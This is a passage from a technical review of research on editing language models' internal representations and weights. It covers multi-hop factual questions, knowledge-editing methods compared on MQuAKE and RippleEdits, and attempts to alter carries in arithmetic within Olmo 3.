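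Some failures have nothing to do with the edit. To answer 6, the model must know how many legs an ant has, and it must be able to combine that fact with an animal it has only inferred. Models often can't do the second part even when they know all the facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two models on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops, and also asked about each hop separately. Their counts give the share of multi-hop questions that a model answered correctly among those where it knew every separate fact:

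| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

These are small, older, unedited models. Even an edit that wrote a new bridge entity perfectly would fail whenever the model couldn't complete the remaining hops.

The edit can also fail because the lens direction captures too little of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found this in a 192-trial test that Wang and Reid later repeated. The prompts name a concept, and the model has to apply different operations to it. For example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. An edit that only favoured "Beijing" would give the wrong answer to the language question. Across sixteen such prompt templates, 76 of the 192 swaps put the target answer first.

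Most failures occurred when the original concept's direction was only weakly present before the edit. Directions for country names were most strongly present and those for number words least, which matters for attempts to edit arithmetic. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total from 76 to 101, but had the opposite effect in the looped models Ouro and Huginn.

### Does the new concept lead to the answer or contain it?

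A swap could produce the target answer without any second lookup. The direction for "ant" might overlap with the direction for "6", so that writing one also writes some of the other. Or a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might represent Frenchness in general rather than identify France as a separate step. That representation would give "Paris" when combined with "capital city" and "France" when combined with "country". Swapping France for China would then change the answer by changing this shared component.

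On either explanation, swapping the bridge entity would be a weaker version of swapping the answer, so the two swaps should work at about the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested both swaps over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. The bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Over some layers, then, the model already depends on the bridge entity, but editing the answer does not yet have its full effect. This is expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

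The 17% is a median, and individual prompts can differ. Researchers outside Anthropic repeated the swaps on Qwen3.6-27B, using a lens built from only 25 prompts. They reproduced the broad pattern, but on some of the prompts they inspected, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the bridge entity. For those prompts, the shared-component explanation remains possible.

Two of Gurnee and colleagues' examples outside factual recall are harder to explain by association. In one, the model sees a record of choices between A and B that ends in A, learns that the last outcome made it happy or sad, and has to choose again. The lens shows "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt. When the experimenters swapped the two plans, the model's answer changed from A to B on the happy prompt and from B to A on the sad one. "Switch" has no fixed association with the letter B, so the model must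 have combined the plan with its memory of the last choice. With only two possible answers, one flip could have been an accident, but damage that favours B would not also change B to A.

In the other example, the model was writing a rhyming couplet and planned to end it with "fight". Replacing the planned word with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned word influenced the words leading up to it.

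Gurnee and colleagues also tested which part of a bridge entity's representation produces this effect. For each entity in a set of 90 two-hop prompts, they averaged the activations from other prompts that implied the same entity through different clues, then subtracted the average over all entities. They split the resulting vector into a combination of 25 lens directions, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. Then they swapped each part separately.

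| What they exchanged | Target answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The two lens directions, as in the earlier tests | 60% |
| The lens part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder contains most of the information that a probe could find, but it has much less influence on the answer. As the last row shows, that influence comes mostly from later layers copying the new entity into the lens directions. When they couldn't do this, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%. An experimenter who finds the bridge entity with an ordinary probe and edits along the probe's direction is therefore mostly changing parts of the activation that hardly affect the answer.

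### Editing the country, or the country and its capital

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended these edits to a longer chain. They showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and asked questions whose answers depended first on the country and then on its capital. For example, the model might have to name the administrative division containing the capital. For the Canadian flag, the chain runs from Canada to Ottawa to Ontario, none of which appear in the question.

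Their main edit works like the swap in distributed alignment search, except that the directions come from the lens instead of training. They choose a set of directions for the original country and another for the new one, then run the model on the new country's flag and copy over the part of the activation that lies along both sets. Choosing more directions makes the edit wider. The narrowest set has only the country's name, and a wider one adds related word forms, such as "Canadian". A third kind comes from a search for the directions that best reproduce the model's activation for the country, and these can include associated words such as "maple".

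When questions were only about the country, even the narrowest set changed nearly every answer. For questions about the capital, the broadest set of word forms, about eight directions per country, changed fewer than half of the answers to the target, while five directions from the search changed nearly all of them. Huang and Wang also tried the simple two-direction exchange that Gurnee and colleagues had used. In their example, the edited model called the Canadian flag Australia's but still gave Ottawa as the capital, so a check of the named country alone would have missed the failure.

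The test of the longer chain used 40 cases, with questions about administrative divisions, rivers, airport codes, railway stations, legislatures and the opening years of metro systems. Changing the country alone was sometimes enough to produce the intended answer. Replacing Canada with Greece changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Replacing Denmark with Jamaica in a question about an airport code changed the answer from Copenhagen's CPH to Singapore's SIN, instead of the intended KIN for Kingston.

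Editing the capital as well as the country increased the share of target answers for every set of directions. When only the country was edited, the 25 directions from the search produced more target answers than either set of word forms and left fewer original answers in place. Replacing the entire internal state with the one from the run on the other flag produced the target answer in all 40 cases. This confirms that the model could produce the target answers, but it is not a precise edit.

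The second edit helped, so the first must have been incomplete. If the model had worked out the capital from the edited country alone, it would already have represented Athens, and writing in Athens again would have changed nothing. In at least some cases, the original capital or another wrong value must have remained. The Canadian flag is still in the input, so later layers can read it again. Some information about Canada also lies outside the edited directions, and the model may connect the flag to Ottawa without first identifying the country.

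A second set of tests on the same model supports the idea of several routes. Huang and Wang replaced the flag with a plain grey image, which made the model's answer wrong. They then restored only the country component from the original run. With 35 directions, this recovered about 85% of the capitals. In the opposite test, they kept the flag but replaced the country component with the one from the grey image, and few answers became wrong. Only 15% of examples passed both tests. The country component is usually sufficient to produce the capital, but usually not necessary. In all three model families they tested, larger models depended on it less.

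Huang and Wang compared editing the country with editing both the country and the capital, but they did not edit the capital alone. This leaves open why the joint edit worked better, since it replaces more of the activation and also places a correct value one step closer to the answer. If editing only the capital had worked equally well, the country edit would have contributed nothing to the final answer, and the improvement would have come from skipping a hop.

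### One hop at a time, or many facts at once?

The effect of a bridge edit depends on how models answer such questions. Under what Liu and colleagues call the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis, a model resolves the hops in order. Earlier layers identify the spider, and later layers look up how many legs it has. If so, an edit to the bridge entity should work only within a limited range of layers. The model's own first lookup would overwrite an earlier edit, and a later edit would come after the second lookup had already used the original entity. An edit within the right range should change every later item to match, however many hops remain.

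The clearest support comes from small models trained for the purpose. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on invented people and their relations, with questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The models learned to answer new four-hop questions perfectly, though in the larger of two datasets this took 100 times as many training questions as two-hop questions did.

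To find out when the four-hop model used each entity, Yao and colleagues patched its activations at the last token, using source questions that differed from the target question in only one entity of the chain. Suppose that is the first bridge entity. Before the model has used it, the patch should lead to a wrong second entity. Afterward, both runs hold the same second entity, so the patch should do no harm. Patches for the first entity had their strongest effect in the first layer, patches for the second mainly in layers two and three, and those for the third and fourth in deeper layers still. They measured how far the correct answer's probability fell, but did not count how often the model gave the answer that the patched entity implied. The experiment therefore shows when each entity matters, but not that a patch can control the answer.

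They also proved that this kind of reasoning needs more layers as the number of hops k grows, provided that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, p the number of bits of precision, d the width of the model and H its number of attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem shows that the requirement grows in proportion to k, but sets no practical limit on a four-hop question.

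Ordinary pretrained models fit this picture less well. Liu and colleagues took the MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 had answered correctly and looked for each entity in the hidden states. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model describe it. The table gives the earliest layer, on average, at which an entity became readable, either at the end of the question's subject or at the question's last token.

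| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | First bridge entity, at the last token | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 7.81 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 9.91 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 13.00 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 4.61 | 11.81 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 4.08 | 17.75 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 5.61 | 19.43 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at layer 4.24 on average, earlier than any layer in the table for the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. A model that strictly resolved one hop after another could not produce a readable answer before resolving the entities it depends on. The effect grows with the number of hops, and it is absent from two-hop questions when the answer is compared with the bridge entity at the subject. It is weaker in GPT-J, where the answer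 to longer questions becomes readable before the bridge entity does at the last token, but never before the bridge entity does at the subject.

Their own explanation is that early layers recall many facts that the wording makes likely, at several positions at once, and later attention layers extract the answer from these facts. On this account, the bridge entity is one of several sources of support for the original answer. Changing it would weaken that answer but leave its other support in place, and the problem should get worse with more hops. Editing a later item should then help even after an earlier one has been edited successfully.

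However, a model may not use an answer that can be read from its early layers. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing activations in a normal run with activations from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last tokens lowered the correct answer's probability more than disturbing the subject did, and this effect increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. Llama 3 had the most striking inversion, but it therefore seems to rely on it less. Patchscopes may also make an answer appear earlier than it is, because the model processes the inserted state through further layers before describing it.

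The swap experiments on Claude don't settle the dispute, because they use two-hop questions, where editing the bridge entity could work under either account. Huang and Wang found that editing the capital as well as the country helped. This would be expected if the model recalls from several sources, but also if it recalls in stages and the country edit only partly succeeded. A more informative experiment would change the first bridge entity of a four-hop question and check whether the second and third change to match before the answer does. The same test would be useful for methods that assume an ordered circuit when editing stored facts.

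The position of the edit in the prompt matters as well as the layer. Huang and Wang describe an experiment by Zahedi and colleagues (2026) on questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state or country. The state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name changed the answer more often than swapping it at the end.

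Sometimes there is no bridge entity to edit. Wang and Reid asked their looped models which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. They counted the places (combinations of layer and token position) where each concept was among the most active. Ouro correctly answered with the Italian lira. Its count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loops, while its count for "euro" peaked at 259 in the second loop and then fell to 188. Huginn answered with the euro. Words related to Italy appeared at only 5 places across its 67 layers, which would have left an experimenter almost nothing to replace with Spain. Huginn had apparently gone straight from "currency" and "2002" to the wrong answer.

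### Moving a bridge entity between contexts

A swap along fixed directions relies on the model representing "spider" in much the same way whichever clue led to it. Researchers can test this by transplanting the representation from one prompt to another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using an eight-layer transformer they had trained on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own and some facts combined in two-hop questions.

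In this model, the bridge entity was clearly present by layer five at the position of the first relation. Zhang and colleagues replaced it there with a representation of the same entity from a different single-fact prompt. If the two were interchangeable, the answer would stay correct. They also replaced the state at the position of the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, to make sure that the original answer hadn't already reached that position. Early in training, most replacements of the bridge entity failed. The success rate later rose together with the model's accuracy on new two-hop questions, so the model learned to combine facts as its representations of each entity became consistent. Replacing the bridge entity's representation with random noise lowered the success rate, which confirms that the model used that representation.

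Even with a consistent bridge entity, accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact had never appeared as the second hop of a training question, although the model knew that fact on its own. Zhang and colleagues trace this to what the upper layers had learned. On single-fact questions, the lower layers find the answer by layer five, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map could imitate the upper layers almost perfectly on these questions, but less well on two-hop questions, where they had to combine the bridge entity with a second relation. The upper layers had never had to do this for facts seen only on their own, so even a perfect edit to the bridge entity would fail for those facts.

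They fixed this by making the lower and upper four layers share weights, so that the model could look up any fact a second time. The model then generalised to every type of two-hop question. Repeating layers, which helped Ouro and Huginn undo edits, can thus also let a model apply a stored fact to an entity it has only inferred.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a more basic obstacle in a GPT-2 model trained on facts of the form "a leads to b" and "b leads to c". They took the hidden state from just before the model answered b and inserted it where b would normally be the input to the second fact. For combinations outside the training set, the model completely failed to produce c. It had not learned that b as an answer and b as an input were the same thing. Adding training examples that only asked the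 model to repeat b made the insertion work. Pretraining includes plenty of repeated text, which may be one reason swaps work in pretrained models.

The repaired model may not have reasoned in two steps, though. Lin and colleagues found that a much simpler network could also answer the two-hop questions. It adds up one set of output scores per input token, so it cannot first find b and then look up c. Training pushes it towards weights that reuse the same structure for related tasks, so the scores for a come to favour c directly. As they increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, the simple network and the standard GPT-2 lost accuracy together, which suggests that GPT-2 was using a similar shortcut. They report that correct two-hop answers in fine-tuned mainstream language models also coincide with a direct link from subject to answer.

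A bridge edit could appear to succeed even in the simple network. The scores for each b favour its own c, so adding the scores for a different b would raise that b's answer without a second lookup. Producing the target answer therefore doesn't by itself show that a later step used the edited entity. The comparison of layers in Sonnet 4.5 is stronger evidence, because a direct link gives no reason to expect the bridge swap to take effect before the answer swap.

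## Does rewriting a stored fact change the conclusions that depend on it?

A developer who wants to correct an outdated fact in a model needs a more lasting change than an activation swap, and may edit the weights instead. Suppose a model learned that Boris Johnson is the British Prime Minister, and the developer changes this to Rishi Sunak. When asked who is married to the British Prime Minister, the model should now name Akshata Murty instead of Carrie Johnson. The edit did not add that answer to the model, so the answer changes correctly only if the model looks up the spouse of Sunak, the bridge entity.

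### How locate-then-edit methods write a fact

Locate-then-edit methods find the weights from which a model retrieves a fact and change only those. They treat a weight matrix W inside an MLP as a lookup table. The matrix receives a key k, a vector that encodes the subject (here the United Kingdom), and returns a value Wk, which adds information about that subject to the residual stream. ROME takes the subject's key k\* and finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rishi Sunak". He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give the update that connects the two:

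Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. Multiplying out gives Ŵk\* = v\*, so the edited subject gets exactly the new value. Any other key k gets the same change, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

The fraction of the change applied is 1 for k\* and should be close to 0 for unrelated subjects. If a rephrased question produces a key with a fraction of 0.5, the edit applies only half of the change.

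MEMIT spreads the update over several early layers and can write many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions that hardly affect other stored facts. WISE adds a second set of weights in later layers, which the model uses instead of the originals when the input resembles an edited fact. With all of these methods, the edit takes effect only if the right vector reaches the edited layer.

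### MQuAKE and RippleEdits

The question about the Prime Minister's spouse comes from *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark that tests edited models on questions with two to four hops. Some of its edits are invented, and others reflect real changes over time. Models edited with the methods of the time usually answered direct questions about the new fact correctly, but often failed on questions that depended on it.

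Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test, two of which use two-hop questions. The edited fact comes first in one kind, as in the question about the Prime Minister, and last in the other. For example, after an edit to the musician Prince's siblings, the model has to name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The remaining tests cover logical implications, other names for the subject, and facts that should stay the same.

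Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that the model could recall directly and test questions whose original answers it had known. Even so, GPT-2 edited with ROME correctly answered only 38% of each kind of two-hop question. The researchers also classified 200 of ROME's failures on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Most were disruptions in which the model declined to answer (45% of the failures) or produced a wrong object or unrelated text. The model gave the original answer in only 20.5%.

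### Why a later lookup can miss the edit

Suppose the editor uses ROME at layer 5 to change who Sunak's spouse is, but not who the Prime Minister is. A direct question contains Sunak's name, so layer 5 receives the key that retrieves the new spouse. If the question instead asks about the Prime Minister's spouse, the model has to work out that the Prime Minister is Sunak. If it does so only at layer 10, layer 5 has already run, and later layers supply the original spouse from their own weights.

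Changing the Prime Minister has the opposite problem. The question mentions Britain, so an edit in an early layer receives the key that triggers it. An edit in a late layer may produce Sunak only after the model has already looked up the spouse.

He and colleagues tested both cases by applying ROME to GPT-J at different layers. The last column comes from a separate test of whether the model still preferred the original answers for similar subjects.

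| Edited layers | Two-hop accuracy, first fact edited | Two-hop accuracy, second fact edited | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Editing later layers helped when the second fact had changed and hurt when the first had. Edits at later layers also worked poorly on rephrased questions, which explains part of the decline for the first fact. The similarity between a subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. The opposite trends remained after He and colleagues adjusted for the problem with rephrasing.

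Writing the same fact into six layers gave later lookups more chances to retrieve it. The improvement came only from questions where the second fact had changed, and the edit also affected most similar subjects.

An edit can also be too strong. After an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, a model asked which country that building is in may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". When He et al. excluded the bridge entity (the Eiffel Tower in this example) as an answer, the number of correct answers after a layer 5 edit rose from 85 to 121, compared with a rise from 121 to 125 in the unedited model.

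### CaKE: training a model to use the new fact

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bases its editing method on an account of how models answer two-hop questions. In this account, early layers identify the bridge entity at the end of the phrase that describes it, middle layers copy the entity and the second relation to the last token, and later layers use both to find the answer.

The test replaced one item at a time at the last token. In a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, replacing France with China should give "Renminbi", and replacing "official currency" with "capital" should give "Paris".

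| Model | Replacing the entity gives the target answer | Replacing the relation gives the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.35% | 56.20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.29% | 55.40% |

The later layers can therefore use a new bridge entity when it reaches them. The account is less well supported for relations, where the figures are lower.

Yao, Fang and colleagues then examined questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts. When Llama never managed to use the second fact in any two-hop question, the bridge entity was readable at the last token in only 17.7% of cases, and on average not until layer 21 of 32. Copying the entity to the last token from the earlier phrase corrected many of these answers. When the model could use the second fact in some other question, the bridge entity was usually present, but the answer often wasn't. Feeding a later state back into an earlier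 layer worked better for these cases, which the researchers took as evidence that the signal had been too weak.

CaKE trains the model on tasks that require the new fact at different stages. Suppose the edit changes a person's citizenship from Switzerland to Japan. The training data contains three kinds of text:

- plain statements that the person is a citizen of Japan, in several wordings
- puzzles that describe the person indirectly, for example by giving the colours of three people's clothes and asking for the citizenship of the one in green, so that the model has to retrieve the new fact after identifying the person
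- puzzles that use the new fact as a bridge, for example by saying that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asking which page shows the person's country

A language model writes these tasks from templates. The editor then trains the edited model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to its layers. The table gives the results on MQuAKE's invented edits. IFMET is a locate-then-edit method that changes both early and late layers.

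| Method | Separate hops, Llama 3 8B | Multi-hop, Llama 3 8B | Multi-hop, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 10.7% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| WISE | 38.2% | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| IFMET | 81.9% | 23.2% | 25.7% |
| LoRA on the new facts alone | 66.0% | 27.6% | 24.9% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 61.4% |

On edits reflecting real changes over time, CaKE reached 81.4% with Llama and 87.8% with Qwen. On the invented edits, its advantage over plain LoRA was smaller with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where CaKE scored 65.4% and LoRA scored 53.2%. After editing, Llama 3 8B scored within about one point of the unedited model on four general benchmarks.

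Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, changed where the training happens. Their method, MCircKE, estimates which connections matter for a multi-hop prompt and trains only the components they connect. In GPT-2 Large, they found that multi-hop questions used components in the middle and late layers that were inactive when the model recalled the same fact directly. An edit placed by studying direct recall would miss these. However, MCircKE needs to know in advance which chain the fact will be part of. Its results on GPT-J also show how accuracy varies with the number of hops:

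| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 32.9% | 17.6% | 17.1% |
| CaKE | 61.8% | 46.8% | 62.6% |
| MCircKE | 64.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |

Accuracy on MQuAKE does not fall steadily as questions get longer. However, a question's length doesn't show how many steps follow an edit, because the edited fact can be anywhere in the chain and several facts can be edited at once. If only the last fact in a four-hop question is edited, no steps follow the edit.

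Results also depend on how answers are scored. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that its method's relative advantage over the strongest alternative grew from 6.3% at two hops to 15.8% at four. But the test requires only that the new answer be more probable than the original, so a model can pass while giving a third answer.

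Control can also decline as edits accumulate. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), AlphaEdit's multi-hop accuracy fell from 16% after 100 edits to almost zero after 3,000. Norm anchoring, a technique for keeping a long series of edits stable, held it at 17%.

### Repeating the new fact or reasoning from it

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that MQuAKE's averages combine two different abilities. For a two-hop question about the Prime Minister's spouse, if the edit changes Sunak's spouse, the correct answer is the name the model was just trained to say. If the edit instead makes Sunak the Prime Minister, the answer is a fact about him that the model already knew. Only the second case tests whether the model can draw a conclusion from the edit. Of the 300 two-hop cases Shi used for Qwen2.5, 241 ended in the newly written name, and models edited by ordinary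 fine-tuning answered 81–89% of questions of that kind correctly.

Shi then tested 213 questions in which the new fact served only as a bridge:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE, Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

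On these questions, CaKE did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and AlphaEdit did much better than both. AlphaEdit's low overall scores come from questions that never name the edited subject, of which it answered 2–12% correctly. CaKE's result was the same on RippleEdits, where it correctly answered about 30% of the questions that use the new fact as a bridge.

The wrong answers either followed from the old fact or merely repeated the new one. After an edit that moved the invention of gelato to Portugal, the models edited with fine-tuning and with CaKE both still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. After an edit that moved the band The Fireballs to England, both gave "England" as the head of state of the band's country.

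To find the cause, Shi examined the model's state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country where gelato originated", which the edit changes from Italy to Portugal. In Qwen2.5, the second lookup draws on this position until about layer 24 of 28. At that layer, the state was closer to the new entity than to the original one in 23% of questions before the edit. This rose to only 38% after fine-tuning and 37% after CaKE. The model had learned to give the new entity when asked directly, but in most questions the phrase still represented the original one.

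Shi then replaced the state at that position with the unedited model's representation of the new entity. For every method that had performed poorly, accuracy in Qwen2.5 rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the original entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The second lookup still worked when it received the new entity, so the edit had failed to supply it.

LEGIBLE trains the model to make this replacement itself. It adds two terms to the usual fine-tuning loss L_LM:

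L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h_t(d) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

Here h_t(d) is the edited model's state at layer t after a description d, such as "the country where gelato originated". The target e_t(o) is the original model's state after it reads the new entity's name o in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Portugal". L_keep discourages changes to how the model represents the same kind of description for a few other subjects, and w weights both terms.

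The edited facts supported further conclusions more often than the models' original facts did, but the edits were not precise. LEGIBLE preserved 46–66% of the correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, such as the origins of other foods. CaKE preserved 25–39%, and the general benchmarks had not revealed this damage. AlphaEdit preserved 93–99%.

### Putting the new fact in the prompt

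An editor can also state the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues did this with a sentence that began "Imagine that". Averaged over their tests, this method scored more than 10 percentage points higher than ROME on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA. When the method failed on LLaMA, the model usually declined to answer and gave the original answer in only 11% of cases.

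When a new fact is in the prompt, every layer processes the new name and later positions can retrieve it through attention, so using the fact doesn't depend on a key reaching one edited layer. Shi measured how much this matters on a benchmark by Balesni and colleagues, which links fictional people to real things. For example, a person works at a bridge, and the model has to name the bridge's city. Llama 3 8B answered 67% of questions correctly when the question named the bridge. When fine-tuning had stored the link in the weights, it answered only 17% correctly, although it recalled every link when asked directly. LEGIBLE raised this to 49%. Most of the loss therefore occurs between the stored fact and the second lookup. Naming the bridge also removes the first hop, so 67% is an upper limit on the accuracy that storing the link could achieve.

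Keeping facts outside the weights doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. MeLLo stores edits in a separate list and prompts the model to split a question into parts and check each answer against the list. In tests by Yao, Fang and colleagues, it answered only 16% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions with Llama 3 8B and 6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. The models often failed to follow the procedure.

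*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on reasoning that a teacher model had written with the new fact in its prompt. When the prompt stated the fact in one sentence, the teacher sometimes wrote that it contradicted real-world knowledge. Models trained on such reasoning treated the fact as temporary input. Presenting the fact within a background story worked much better.

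Shi tried to transfer the prompt's effect by training the model's representation of the bridge description to match its state when the prompt contained the new fact. Accuracy was 25–32%, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. A prompted fact may therefore work mainly because the model can attend to the new name in the prompt, even if its representation of the description still encodes the original entity.

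## Can the intermediate values of a calculation be changed?

Arithmetic is a stricter test of editing than factual recall, because changing one step of a calculation determines exactly one new correct answer. Some intermediate values are results that one operation passes to the next, such as 21 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Others are used within a single operation, and the main example is the carry in column addition.

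### A carry worked by hand

Number the columns from the right, starting with the units column as 0. Column i contains the digits a_i and b_i and receives a carry c_i from the column to its right. It produces a total r_i, a written digit y_i and a carry for the next column:

r_i = a_i + b_i + c_i

y_i = r_i mod 10

c_(i+1) = ⌊r_i / 10⌋

In 368 + 257, the units column gives 8 + 7 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. The tens column gives 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 625.

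Suppose an experimenter sets the carry into the tens column to 0. The tens total falls from 12 to 11, so the written digit becomes 1, 1 is still carried to the hundreds, and the answer is 615. In 348 + 257 = 605, the same edit lowers the tens total from 10 to 9. Nothing is then carried to the hundreds, so two digits change and the answer is 595.

A precise edit has to produce the correct result in both cases. It also has to leave the units digit at 5, even though that digit and the carry both come from the total of 15.

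### Edits to the carry in Olmo 3

Dalton (November 2026) tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of its later training. The first checkpoint follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. The second follows DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and the final one follows reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Dalton compared the effects of internal edits on the SFT and final checkpoints.

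Probes could read the carries only moderately well. At the end of the prompt, the probes were right 71–74% of the time, compared with 55–57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, their accuracy was 57–61%.

The first edit moved the activation along the probe's own direction, u, until it reached the average position for the opposite carry. Dalton compared this with edits of the same size along random directions, measuring how much each raised the log-probability of the predicted answer relative to the original. The probe direction did no better than the random ones. The difference was 0.004 nats for the SFT checkpoint and −0.002 for the final one. A change of 0.004 nats alters the odds by less than half a percent.

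Distributed alignment search (DAS) was much less constrained. It was trained on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems with opposite carries, and the chosen edit was applied at layer 7, just before the model calculated the target column. The edit was broad, since the subspaces DAS found covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions. The main patching test replaced the layer 27 activations of the eight tokens before the target column's calculation. The table shows each method's results on 64 held-out pairs.

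| Result | DAS, SFT checkpoint | DAS, final checkpoint | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted complete answer | 1.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% | – |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% | 92.2% |

DAS failed differently in the two checkpoints. In the final checkpoint it usually had no effect, but it changed the target digit in nine pairs and gave the complete predicted answer in eight of them. In the SFT checkpoint it changed the target digit once and damaged other digits in more than a third of the pairs. The subspaces did about as badly on the 256 pairs that Dalton had used to choose among them, so the search had never found a good one.

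Patching had a weak effect in the predicted direction in an exploratory sample of 15 pairs taken from naturally written reasoning. It raised the log-probability of the predicted digit by 0.2–0.4 nats, but raised that of the complete answer by at most 0.13 nats.

Dalton limits the conclusion to these edits at these places, since other settings of the same methods might still control the carry.

### Hiding the written carry

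When a model reasons in writing, its carries also appear in the text, where later steps can access them through attention. Dalton's attention-suppression tests blocked this route by preventing later positions from attending to a chosen span of the reasoning at any layer, while leaving the text unchanged.

Dalton first hid the span that applies a carry, such as "The hundreds place is 2+4+1 (carry)". This changed the relevant digit barely more often than hiding a random span did. But the preceding span usually contains the same carry, as in "write down 2, carry over 1", so Dalton then hid both together and compared this with hiding a random pair of spans. All three checkpoints continued from reasoning that the final checkpoint had written.

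| Checkpoint | Correct with nothing hidden | Random pair hidden | Both carry spans hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

The models evidently relied on the written carry and could take it from either span. An internal edit that leaves both spans readable therefore competes with the carry written there. But hiding both spans also changed digits in other columns and made the model less likely to finish its answer, so the missing carry may not explain the whole drop. The sample was small, with at most 51 problems, and when the target digit was measured alone, the results differed clearly from those for the random pair only at the final checkpoint.

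A span mostly influenced the spans soon after it. In the final checkpoint, hiding a span changed the predictions for the next span about 65 times as much as it changed those for spans eleven or more steps later. An early step can still affect the answer by changing the next step, which changes the one after that.

Supplying wrong text had a stronger effect than any of the internal edits. Dalton took ten problems that both checkpoints could solve without reasoning but that the SFT checkpoint had answered wrongly after reasoning. Given that faulty reasoning, the SFT checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final checkpoint did so on seven.

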